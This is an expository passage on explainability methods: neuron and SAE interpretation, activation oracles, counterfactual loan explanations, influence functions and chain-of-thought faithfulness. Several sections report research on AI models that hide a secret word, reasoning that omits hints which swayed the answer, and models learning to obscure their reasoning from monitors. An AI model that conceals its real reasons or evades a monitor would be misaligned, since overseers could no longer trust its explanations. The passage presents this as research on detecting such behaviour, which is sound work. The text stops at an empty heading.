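SAEs have several problems. They never rebuild activations exactly, so part of the model's computation ends up in an error term that nobody can read. One concept may split into several narrow features. A general feature may also have gaps. For example, a "US states" feature may not fire on "Texas" because a separate Texas feature already covers it. When the model changes, engineers have to train a new SAE or at least check the old one. Researchers could easily accept these problems while neurons seemed unreadable.

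### How a language model describes units, and how to score the result

A large model has far too many units for people to describe by hand. In the standard automatic approach, software gives a second language model the passages that activate a unit most and prompts it for a short description. Two tests then measure the quality of the description on passages that the second model was not given when writing it.

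In a detection test, a judge reads a unit's description and a passage, then decides whether the unit fires anywhere in the passage. Tigges and colleagues' judges were right 95% of the time, but the passages without the unit's concept were random text. A vague description such as "American places" would do well on this test even if the unit fired only on "Colorado". Passages about other states would be a harder and more useful comparison.

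A simulation test requires more precision because the judge has to predict the activation for every token. Suppose the real activations for "the old ship sank" are 0, 0, 8 and 4. Given the description "ships", the judge predicts 0, 0, 10 and 0. The correlation between the predicted and real activations is 0.87. It falls short of 1 because the description leaves out whatever made the unit fire on "sank".

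*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses such scores to improve descriptions as well as to grade them. One language model lists everything that the passages that activate a neuron most strongly might have in common, and others break this list into simple conditions and group similar ones. For each group, another model repeatedly rewrites the description, given the scores of all earlier attempts. In three small language models, this raised the correlation by about 0.05 to 0.10, with most of the gain coming within five rounds. The final average correlations ranged from 0.39 to 0.66, depending on the model and layer, so the descriptions left much of the neurons' behaviour unexplained.

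Tigges and colleagues tested simulated activations by their effect on the model's predictions. They switched a neuron off, which made the predictions worse, and then replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired. Unlike a correlation, which counts every token equally, this measure gives more weight to activations that affect the model's predictions more.

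All these scores depend on the test passages. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), testingthewaters asks which texts the Goodfire results came from, and suggests trying gibberish, prompts designed to bypass safety training, and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. Engineers most need explanations for unusual behaviour, where a description that works on ordinary web text may fail.

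### Asking a model about activations

Instead of describing units one by one, an engineer can ask a language model what a whole set of activations contains. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned copies of language models to answer such questions about the original model. The question contains one placeholder token for each activation vector. At each placeholder, the software adds the vector v to the oracle's own activations h, scaled to the same length:

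h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖.

The oracle then answers in ordinary text. It was trained on about a million examples of three types: questions about the instructions a model had received, yes/no questions about a text, and predictions of the words just before or after the tokens that the activations came from. Training took ten hours on one high-end processor for a model with 8 billion parameters.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models with known secrets. In one test, a model gave hints about a secret word that it had been trained never to say. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On three of four tasks, the oracle matched or beat every alternative, including methods that only prompted the model. However, it was usually wrong about the secret word and gave no warning when it was. Karvonen and colleagues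 acknowledge that the oracles often guess incorrectly, because their training did not teach them to express uncertainty.

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tried the published oracles on more realistic tasks. When a model was working out the number of ways to arrange plates around a table, the oracle's output described the model as considering arrangements of the letters in "BANANA". When a model was counting ice cubes in a frying pan, the output described uncertainty about the number of fish in a pond. Almost half of the answers (49.4%) were vague. One example was "The model is uncertain about its calculations", which is true of most mathematics problems and hard to refute.

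Even a correct answer may not come from reading the model's state. An oracle is trained extensively to recover nearby words from activations, so it may reconstruct the text and answer from that. Jakkli and colleagues call this text inversion. An engineer could get the same answer by giving the text to any language model. The oracle is also a capable language model itself, so it may answer from its own knowledge. On questions about topics censored in China, an oracle that received no activations did at least as well as one that received them.

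In one experiment, Jakkli and colleagues separated these possibilities by giving a model either a complete puzzle or one missing a key fact, and inserting the same words at the same point in its reasoning. The oracle received activations for identical words in two different situations. It gave the same verdict on whether information was missing in 53 of 54 cases, and never identified the missing fact. On another task, detecting when a user's stated preference had changed the model's answer, the oracle's AUROC was at most 0.60. A probe reached 0.77, but they tested it on its own training data, which inflates its score.

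*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the poor performance to how researchers score yes/no answers. The oracles tested tended to say "no" to everything. On one task similar to the preference test, an oracle was right only 50% of the time, but it usually gave "yes" a higher probability when "yes" was the correct answer (AUROC 0.83). Bauer and colleagues also improved the training, mainly with questions about what a model will write next that are hard to answer from the preceding text alone. The new oracles were more specific and made up less, but still hallucinate frequently, according to the paper.

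Repeating the question helps, as it does for other answers from language models. On a secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues took ten answers per case and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed, 94.3% were right. Only 19.4% of cases passed this filter, so the engineer would have no answer for the rest.

An oracle's failure to mention a concept is also weak evidence that the concept is absent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes whether a concept is present in the activations from whether the oracle can put it into words, and describes fine-tuned oracles that fail to report particular concepts. Since an oracle starts as a copy of the model it examines, it can also inherit the behaviour the engineer is looking for. *activation oracles significantly underperform without a safe …*, a post on the forum LessWrong,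 reports that oracles trained from models with an unusual behaviour rarely identified that behaviour.

Natural language autoencoders turn activations into text and back, and do not need question-and-answer data. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models, one for each direction, to minimise the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², where h is the original activation vector and ĥ is the one rebuilt from the text. As in a sparse autoencoder, the description must contain enough information to rebuild the activations, but here it consists of sentences instead of a list of feature values. The rebuilt vectors accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

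Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether such a text describes something the model uses. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, about someone who "saw a carrot and had to grab it". The text for the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit, before the model had written the second line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the text, along with related words, rebuilt vectors from both versions, and added the difference between them to the model's activations. When the added difference was large enough, the second line most often ended in "mouse" or "house", though the edit worked only about half the time.

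These texts also contain false details. One might name a particular king when the input mentions only the dynasty. The general theme is usually right, and claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. It's still safer to treat each claim as a hypothesis and check it with an edit like this or a change to the prompt.

### The 2026 dispute over neurons

Sparse autoencoders, oracles and natural language autoencoders all require engineers to interpret the network through a second trained model, which makes its own errors. Several research groups argued in 2026 that much of this extra modelling is unnecessary because neurons can be interpreted directly.

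Arora and colleagues first showed that earlier comparisons had been biased against neurons. In a transformer, each neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed vector, and the layer's output is the sum of these vectors. Earlier work had usually looked at the individual numbers in this sum, each of which mixes contributions from thousands of neurons, whereas Arora and colleagues looked at the activations themselves. They tested subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "are" after "the parents", and needed about a hundredth as many activations as output numbers to reproduce the model's choice. When they also replaced integrated gradients with a form of relevance propagation, about 200 neurons accounted almost fully for the behaviour, roughly as few as with SAE features.

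This result concerns how many neurons a task needs. It does not show that a person can understand each neuron, a stronger claim that Cammarata made in an October essay. Based on preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, the essay estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation, so a neuron with one job when positive and another when negative counts as two poles with one job each.

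Cammarata also disputes the evidence for superposition. In the image network that supplied the classic examples, almost none of the last layer's neurons were interpretable. In a version with a different architecture but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of them were. A neuron that seems to respond to a mixture of concepts often responds to one concept that broadened during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata admits that the 90% figure depends on the threshold between weak and strong activations and on what counts as one job.

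In November, Tigges and colleagues published the accompanying measurements on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. For each token, they set the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied to zero. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either a single role or one role that mattered far more than the others. The researchers accept that some neurons really are polysemantic. The 2.9% is an average over ordinary text, so it could hide a large effect of weak activations on rare inputs.

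In NeuronScope, Liu and colleagues found an average of 2.2 to 2.5 meanings per neuron in two small models and 4.5 to 5.5 in a third. This seems to contradict the picture above, but the two counts define a meaning differently, and neither is much use without its definition. Cammarata treats related uses as offshoots of one job and counts each sign separately, while NeuronScope starts by listing every plausible cue and may count two grammatical uses of the same word as separate meanings.

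*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, examines both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" when it fires in a question about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and in a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs alone, the neuron mixes computer security with religion, and an automatic description of when it fires does not mention the name.

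In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that a neuron's contribution would mean roughly the same thing in most other layers. Facts involved many neurons, as earlier work had suggested, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

To read what a neuron adds, they used the J-lens, which averages gradients to estimate which words a set of activations stands for. In a separate project, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026, *Circuits Updates*) report that very noisy gradients from some positions in the text corrupt this average, and offer an improved lens. The 1% figure could therefore change with a better lens.

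The "John" neuron also shows that even when a neuron responds to one clear thing, that may not be what an engineer needs to detect. A monitor that treated this neuron's activation as a sign of hacking would also flag questions about the Bible.

A study of 23 open models questions whether the findings make large models readable in practice. The pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, kept Goodfire's limit of a 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model needed per token to stay within it. Larger models needed a smaller share. In the Gemma 3 family, it fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed was about 20 times higher. The same happened in all four families of dense models, which use all their neurons for every token:

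| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Someone who read ten neuron descriptions a second would need almost eight hours to get through 286,000 of them, for a single token.

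The study also qualifies Goodfire's figure. The model that Tigges and colleagues tested contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Tigges and colleagues left untouched one shared expert that processes every token. Counting that expert's neurons raises the share of active neurons they kept from about 8% to about 18%, although 12% is enough if the software ranks all the neurons together. In two other models of this type, neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. inneratom-ai has not yet run that check on the model Goodfire used.

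These counts measure how many neurons are needed to preserve all of a model's predictions, so they do not refute Cammarata's claim about individual neurons, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately. An engineer usually asks about only one behaviour, and Arora and colleagues needed only a few hundred neurons for the one they studied. They still consider a reasonably complete set too large for a person to interpret easily, and want better ways to group neurons and describe the groups.

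Neurons are a sensible first tool to try because they need no extra training. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used selected neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering a model's behaviour, they worked about as well as trained methods.

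## Explaining with changed inputs, similar cases and training examples

An explanation can show a refused loan applicant a changed version of the application that would have succeeded, or a past applicant with similar facts. Both are easier to understand and more useful to the applicant than a list of active neurons. An engineer may also want to know which training examples led the model to its output.

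### Searching for the smallest change

A counterfactual search keeps the model fixed and changes the input until the output is the desired one. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, wrote the search as

min over x′, max over λ of λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where x is the real input, x′ the changed one, y′ the desired output and d a measure of distance. The first term penalises missing the desired output, and the second penalises large changes. The software solves for x′, raises λ and solves again until the output is close enough to y′. Any optimiser that can train the network seems to work, because it can adjust the input much as it adjusted the weights. Several random starting points guard against poor solutions and often yield several different counterfactuals.

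The choice of distance matters more than the choice of optimiser. Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k,

where MAD_k is the median distance of feature k from its own median. If that is €10,000 for income and 1 for the number of credit cards, an extra €5,000 of income costs 0.5 and one card fewer costs 1. Adding absolute differences instead of squared ones favours changing a few features and leaving the rest alone.

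They tested this on a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. One student had a grade average of 2.7, an exam score of 18.3 and a below-average prediction. With plain squared distance, the search proposed an impossible grade average of 8.4. Grades vary over a much narrower range than exam scores, so a change that is large for grades counted as small. With the distance above, the search kept the grade average at 2.7 and proposed an exam score of 34.9.

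For both Black students in the example, the search also changed their race to white, which showed that the network's output depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one of the ways to change the output.

The smallest change to an image that alters a classifier's output is often too small for a person to see. Researchers use nearly the same search to build adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a classifier. The altered image usually lies just outside the range of real photographs, so it reveals a weakness in the classifier but does not show which visible features the classification depends on.

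### Changes that a person could make

A counterfactual is valid if it changes the model's output. In *Fair Recourse for All*, Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues (2026) list the other usual requirements: the changed values should be realistic, the changes should be few and small, and the person affected should be able to make them.

Software can use constraints to rule out impossible changes. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) gives examples for lending: age cannot change at will, the number of late payments must be a whole number, and anyone who adds a year of account history also gets a year older. Software can also attach a penalty to each change. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) gives the example of a system that warns a man about his risk of a heart attack. Telling him that a woman would have received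 no warning would be true but useless. An infinite penalty on changing sex steers the search towards changes in daily habits instead.

For the refused applicant in the loan model, removing the missed payment gives a risk of 30 and removing the low income gives 20, so either change alone would lead to approval. Each changes one yes/no fact, so a search that only counts changes ranks them equally. But the applicant cannot undo a missed payment, so only the income change is useful as advice.

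If the payment record is wrong, the other counterfactual is still useful for contesting the refusal. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* stresses that people need very different counterfactuals for contesting a decision than for advice. For example, a counterfactual that changes only a legally protected attribute, such as race, is useless as advice but strong evidence for a complaint.

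The demands also conflict. The nearest point across the threshold may describe a person unlike any real applicant, so a realistic change may have to be larger. According to *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026), there are no clear guidelines for choosing among the quality measures once a counterfactual is valid. One approach is to discard any candidate if another is better on at least one measure and no worse on the rest, then let a person choose from those that remain.

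### Why a feature score is not advice

The applicant's Shapley values are 30 for low income and 20 for the missed payment. These numbers do not show whether one change would be enough. Suppose the lender used a stricter threshold:

| Refusal threshold | What would win approval | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Either change alone | 30 and 20 |
| 25 | Higher income, but not removal of the missed payment alone | 30 and 20 |
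| 15 | Only both changes together | 30 and 20 |

The scores explain the risk, which does not include the threshold. Scoring the decision instead, with 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval, does not solve the problem. The two features get 0.5 each at thresholds of both 40 and 15, although the applicant at 40 needs one change for approval and the applicant at 15 needs two. Fernández-Loría and colleagues give the general version of this example. They also construct a decision in which a feature scores zero, yet changing it alone reverses the outcome.

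Cheon and colleagues used real credit data to measure how often an explanation lists no feature that could win approval if changed alone. They trained models on three public datasets and listed the four highest-scoring features for each refused person, as a US lender might in a refusal letter. For a logistic regression model trained on home-equity loan data, 77.3% of the SHAP lists and 92.7% of the LIME lists contained no such feature.

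Much of this was due to the cases themselves rather than the scoring methods. Of the people refused, 22.2% could not have changed the outcome at all, and 36.8% would have had to change several features together, so no list of single changes could have helped either group. One change would have been enough for the remaining 41.0%, but SHAP named a suitable feature for only 22.7% of all those refused, and LIME for 7.3%. Removing unchangeable features such as age from the SHAP lists raised SHAP's figure only to 29.7%.

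Their alternative is a responsiveness score, the share of a feature's possible changes that would win approval:

μ_j = (feasible changes to feature j that win approval) / (all feasible changes to feature j).

In one of their examples, the model refuses a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor. It would approve this person with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Adding a guarantor always leads to approval, so that feature scores 1. Age scores 0. In the loan model, income scores 1 and the missed payment scores 0.

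Naming a responsive feature can still mislead an applicant if the letter doesn't say how much it must change or in which direction. One applicant was using 99% of their available credit. Cutting this to 66% would have led to approval, but cutting it to 55% would not. Another applicant, with a monthly income of 4,100, could get the loan only by earning at least 581 less. Such results are poor advice for applicants, but they are useful to the lender's engineers because they probably indicate a fault in the model.

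Cheon and colleagues suggest that lenders could withhold explanations from applicants who cannot change the outcome, and alert developers or regulators instead. US law would still require lenders to give these applicants their reasons, so it would be better to give the reasons and add that nothing the applicants could change would have altered the decision.

### Advice that conflicts, expires or defeats itself

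Most loan refusals have many counterfactuals, and whoever picks one decides what the applicant learns. A lender could show only the change that reflects best on its model. The choice can also treat applicants unfairly. Ezzeddine and colleagues describe two people with comparable finances, one told to raise their salary and the other told to find a co-signer and improve their credit score. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several different counterfactuals, which reduces the problem, though a long list is harder to use.

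Lenders also retrain their models. *ElliCE* (2026) points out that a counterfactual valid for one model can fail under another that fits the data almost equally well, so it searches for changes that work across many such models. These changes are usually larger than those that only need to work for one model.

This helps only if the model changes within the limits the search allowed for. Kostrzewa, Stefanowski and Zięba (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift*, generated counterfactuals with a method meant to survive model changes, then updated the models on 2,000 further cases from a slowly changing artificial population. Only 29% of the counterfactuals still worked in the worst setting, compared with 99% to 100% in a milder one. Small regular corrections kept nearly all of them valid, but each correction changes the target for a person already working towards it. A lender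 could instead promise to honour its advice for a fixed period, which would mean approving some loans its newer model would reject.

Advice can even stop working because people follow it. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, imagine an employer whose model favours applicants with a master's degree in software engineering or a lot of activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The degree makes people better engineers, while GitHub activity is mostly a result of being a good engineer and can be faked with a simple tool. If many rejected applicants follow the advice to post more, activity stops predicting skill, the retrained model gives it no weight, and the applicants are rejected again.

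König and colleagues compared three kinds of advice. An ordinary counterfactual is the cheapest changed input that the model accepts. Causal recourse is the cheapest action that probably leads to acceptance, taking into account how one feature affects another. Improvement-focused recourse is the cheapest action that probably makes the person qualified:

minimise cost(x, a) subject to P(qualified after a | x) ≥ t,

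where a is the action and t the required probability. They simulated college admissions using real student data and retrained the model on a mixture in which a third of the data came from people who had followed the advice. For ordinary counterfactuals and causal recourse, the acceptance rate among those people fell by nearly 80%. For improvement-focused recourse it did not fall. The researchers had deliberately made it cheaper to change a symptom of qualification than a cause, so the 80% shows how bad the problem can get, not how bad it usually is.

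To give improvement-focused advice, a lender has to know what causes people to repay, which it can rarely determine from its data. Ordinary searches do without a causal model by treating every feature as separately adjustable. But an applicant who changes jobs to earn more also resets their years with the current employer, and if the model uses both income and job tenure, the applicant may still be rejected. Wachter and colleagues accepted this simplification because accurate causal models are hard to build and people can check their records for errors without one. The simplification is harder to defend when the purpose is advice, but using a wrong causal model can also do harm. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) warns that such a model may recommend actions that achieve nothing.

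### How hard it is to find the nearest counterfactual

With 30 yes/no features there are more than a billion possible inputs, too many for the software to try them all. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) collects the known results on how hard these explanations are to compute. Efficient methods that avoid trying every input exist for a single decision tree, a simple linear classifier, and models whose output never falls when an input rises. For ordinary neural networks and ensembles of trees, computing the explanations is NP-hard, which means that no method can be fast in every case unless P = NP. Whether P = NP is an open question, but most researchers expect the answer to be no.

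Finding even a nearly optimal answer is hard in the worst case. Artelt and colleagues prove that, again unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee a result within even an exponentially large factor of the objective's best value. The objective penalises both missing the target and making larger changes to the input. The result holds for neural networks with one hidden layer, ensembles of trees and nearest-neighbour models.

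The proofs concern yes/no inputs and the hardest cases, so they do not show how well search methods do on typical ones. In practice, these methods often find usable counterfactuals. But a lender with a complex model generally cannot guarantee that no smaller change would have worked, and without that guarantee a counterfactual may reveal nothing about the model's other decisions. This is another reason to prefer a small, readable model in lending, because the nearest counterfactual is then often easy to find and check.

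### Similar cases

A nearest-neighbour explanation shows past cases that resemble the present one, with their known outcomes. The software can compare the inputs directly, but comparing activations shows which cases the model itself treats as alike:

1. Run the model on every past case and store the activations of a late layer.
2. Run it on the new input and measure the distance from its activations to each stored set.
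3. Show the closest few cases.

In the toy concrete network, the rejected batch had 200 kilograms of cement per cubic metre, was one week old, and produced activations of 4 and 0. A batch with 175 kilograms and an age of a week and a half produces the same activations, so the network predicts 22 megapascals for both. If the older batch's actual strength was 31 megapascals, the engineer has a reason to test the rejected one before throwing it away.

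A prototype is a typical case that represents a group, such as the past failed batch with the smallest total distance to all other failed batches. The bird classifier builds this idea into the model by comparing parts of photographs with parts of training images. Prototypes give a quick picture of a class but little information about its unusual members.

Both kinds of example leave the reader to judge how much the remaining differences matter. Estate agents face the same problem when they value a house from recent sales nearby, and they solve it by adjusting each sale price for the differences. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Comparables XAI*, do this with a model's own behaviour. Their software moves from the known house to the new one in steps, usually changing one attribute at a time, and records how the model's estimate changes. In one example the known house sold for $600,000:

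| Change to match the new house | Effect | Adjusted price |
|---|---|---|
| Living area from 1,180 to 910 square feet | −$76,800 | $523,200 |
| Condition from 3 to 4 | +$2,800 | $525,900 |
| Distance to downtown from 2.39 to 2.34 miles | +$44,800 | $570,700 |

(The figures are rounded.) A second house, adjusted in the same way from $710,000, came to $662,300. Weighting the two by similarity gave $620,200. The model's own prediction was only $504,600, which a buyer might doubt because the display shows that the model also put both known houses well below their sale prices. The last step is also suspect, because $44,800 is a lot for about 80 metres. An explanation that follows the model closely will reproduce its quirks, and here readers can see one.

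In the main user study, 330 people estimated house prices or salaries, each using one of four types of display. They also gave a range they were 90% sure contained the true value. Those who saw stepwise adjustments made smaller errors and gave narrower ranges than those who saw unadjusted cases, a linear formula fitted to the cases, or simple linear adjustments. The formula and the linear adjustments were no better than unadjusted cases. Two cases worked better than one, but errors rose between three and four cases.

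Participants did not rate the stepwise version as significantly easier to use, and some students in an earlier study found its full table overwhelming. One property professional objected that the houses in the intermediate steps never existed and have no market price. The study measured how well people estimated true values, which differs from knowing when to overrule the model.

### Tracing an output to training examples

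A training case can be similar to the input without having affected the output. Leave-one-out retraining tests an example's effect directly by removing it, training the model again and comparing the outputs. For example, suppose a model always predicts the average strength of its training batches. With batches of 20, 22 and 30 megapascals, it predicts 24. Without the third batch it predicts 21, so that batch raised the prediction by 3 megapascals.

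Nobody can retrain a large model once for every example. Influence functions, a technique from statistics that Koh and Liang brought to modern machine learning in 2017, estimate the result from the trained model alone. If n is the number of examples, removing example z changes the output f(x) by about

(1/n) × ∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Here ∇L(z) shows how the error on z changes with each weight, and ∇f(x) shows how the output does. H contains the second derivatives of the average training error, which measure how steeply that error rises as the weights move away from their trained values. For the averaging model, with half the squared difference as its error, ∇f = 1, H = 1 and ∇L(z) = 24 − 30 = −6. The estimate is −6/3 = −2, while the true change is −3. With a thousand batches, the estimate would be off by only 0.1%.

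The formula is much harder to apply to neural networks. It assumes that training has brought the error to a minimum, but training usually stops earlier. The number of entries in H is also the square of the number of weights, or 64 billion billion for a model with 8 billion weights. In their 2023 paper *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues applied the method to models with up to 52 billion weights by approximating H layer by layer with products of much smaller matrices. Computing a gradient for every training passage still took too much computation, so for some queries they first selected passages that shared words with the query. This can miss influential passages that use different words.

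Chang and colleagues removed the need for such a filter in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, a 2025 conference paper. They searched a training set of more than 160 billion tokens for examples that influenced a model with 8 billion weights. An ordinary keyword search was better at finding passages that stated the fact in the model's answer, while their gradient method was better at finding passages that made the model more likely to give that answer. Some of those influential passages only reinforced a general expectation, such as which names are common. The two methods' results became more similar as models grew.

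OLMoTrace, a 2025 tool from the Allen Institute for AI, only matches text. Within seconds, it finds training documents that contain the same word sequences as a model's output. This helps users spot copied text or check a claim, but a matching document may have had no effect on the output. If a fact appears in a thousand documents, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so leave-one-out retraining gives each a score near zero. Training text can also influence an output without sharing its words. In the larger models that Grosse and colleagues studied, passages in one language influenced answers in another.

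Influence estimates are still not reliably accurate. Researchers usually check them by removing examples, retraining, and comparing the real changes with the predicted ones. They remove examples in groups because the effect of a single example is often smaller than the random variation between training runs. Ilyas and Engstrom reported in *MAGIC* (2025) that for large models, the estimates of existing methods often correlate only weakly with the real changes. Their method comes close to the best possible result by calculating derivatives through the entire training process, but it must work back through that process for each output it explains, and its results describe a single training run with fixed random choices. This is practical for a few important outputs if the model's developer kept the full training record. For everyday debugging, an engineer can use estimates that need less computation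 to find suspicious groups of examples, then retrain a small model without them to see whether the behaviour goes away.

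## Written explanations by the model itself

A language model can explain its answer when asked, which takes less computation than tracing the answer to training examples. The explanation is in words, so readers don't have to interpret a heat map or a list of scores. How much it reveals depends partly on when the model wrote it and what information the model had.

Suppose a lender uses a language model to assess loan applications, and the screen shows the sentence "The applicant has a low income and has missed a payment, so the risk is too high." It could have come about in three ways:

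| Text | How it comes about | What it could be evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before the answer, or "chain of thought" | The model writes out steps and then a decision | The steps that led to the decision, if the decision depends on them |
| Justification after the answer | The model writes "refuse" and then its reasons | A sound case for refusing; the real cause only if the model can still recover it from its activations |
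| Retelling | Another method computes feature scores or a counterfactual, and a language model turns them into prose | Whatever the scores or the counterfactual are evidence of, if the prose repeats them correctly |

A language model generates one token at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. Reasoning written before the answer can therefore affect it, while a later justification cannot. This makes the reasoning more promising as an explanation, but the model's activations may already have determined the answer before it wrote the first step. Some chat products also show users a summary instead of the original reasoning, which may introduce further errors. A developer who stores any of this text for an investigator should record whether it is the original reasoning, a summary of it, or a later justification.

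### Slipping a hint into the question

Researchers can plant a reason for a model's answer and check whether the explanation mentions it. The main test of faithfulness has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a professor would choose C.
3. Keep the cases in which the answer switches to the hinted option.
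4. Count how many explanations in those cases mention that the hint played a part.

The test of whether a model's explanation mentions a hint that influenced its answer goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023). They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 questions from 13 reasoning tasks. In one version the user suggested an answer, and in another the prompt contained worked examples whose right answer was always option A. When the hints pointed to wrong answers, accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The models wrote plausible reasoning for the wrong options, and only one of the 426 such explanations the researchers read mentioned the hint.

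These models had little training in reasoning before they answered. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on two models with much more of this training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. It used six kinds of hint, including a user's suggestion, an answer hidden in the file's metadata and a note giving an answer obtained through unauthorised access. When the models used a hint, Claude's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time on average and R1's 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was usually longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the omissions were not due to brevity. Both models also mentioned hints less often on harder questions.

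Some answers would have switched even without the hint, because models do not always give the same answer twice, so the study corrects for this. Suppose that after a hint is added to 100 four-option questions, 30 answers move to the hinted option and a total of 10 move to the two options that were neither hinted nor the model's first choice. Chance moved about five answers to each of those two options, so it probably accounts for about five of the 30 as well. If 10 of the 30 explanations mention the hint, the corrected rate is 10 out of 25, or 40%, instead of 10 out of 30.

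A low rate shows that the explanations often leave out something that affected the answer. It does not show deliberate concealment, because a hint might shift the answer without the model representing it as a reason. The test also covers only the influences that researchers thought to plant, so a model whose explanations reliably mention a user's suggestion could still leave out the effect of an applicant's postcode.

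### Cutting and editing the reasoning

Another way to test a model's written reasoning is to change it and see whether the answer changes. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut a model's reasoning short at different points and made it answer immediately. They also inserted mistakes into the reasoning and let the model continue from there.

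For example, a model might calculate that 17 boxes of 24 eggs contain 408 eggs, and that 399 are left after nine break. A researcher changes 408 to 418, deletes everything after it, and has the model continue from there. If the new answer is 409, the model was using the written number. If it is still 399, the model either did not use the number or corrected it, and the researcher has to read the continuation to find out which.

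Writing out the full reasoning, rather than answering straight away, changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time on three of eight multiple-choice tasks, but more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems. Replacing the reasoning with a row of dots did not improve accuracy, which suggests that the model benefited from the content of the text and not just from the extra computation. On most tasks, the largest model's answers depended less on its reasoning than a medium-sized model's did.

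Reasoning can pass the editing test and still fail the hint test. A user's suggestion may bias the first step, each later step may follow from the one before, and the answer may depend on all of them. Editing a step would then change the answer, even though the text never mentions the suggestion. The editing test is enough for an engineer who wants to know whether the text contains the reasoning behind the answer, but an auditor looking for an undisclosed influence needs the hint test.

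### Tasks too hard to do without writing

Most of the hints in these experiments were very easy to use. A model that reads "a professor would choose C" can choose C without writing anything down. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind build on this point by distinguishing reasoning that rationalises an answer from reasoning that computes it. If a task takes more steps than the model can carry out in its activations, it has to write the intermediate results in the text, where someone can read them.

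They repeated earlier experiments but made the hidden behaviour harder, so that the model had to work something out before it could use the hint. The reasoning then revealed what the model was doing. Models could learn to obscure this, but only with substantial help, such as detailed instructions written by people or repeated practice against the system checking them. The research organisation METR also replaced Anthropic's simple hints with ones that required calculation. It reported in 2025 that models almost always wrote out the calculation when they could not do it otherwise.

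This is good evidence that written reasoning can expose a complicated plan. It is much less reassuring for a refused loan applicant, because a model can apply a bias against a neighbourhood as easily as it can follow a professor's suggestion, without writing out its reasoning. The argument also depends on how much a model can do without writing, which varies between models.

### What developers reported in 2026

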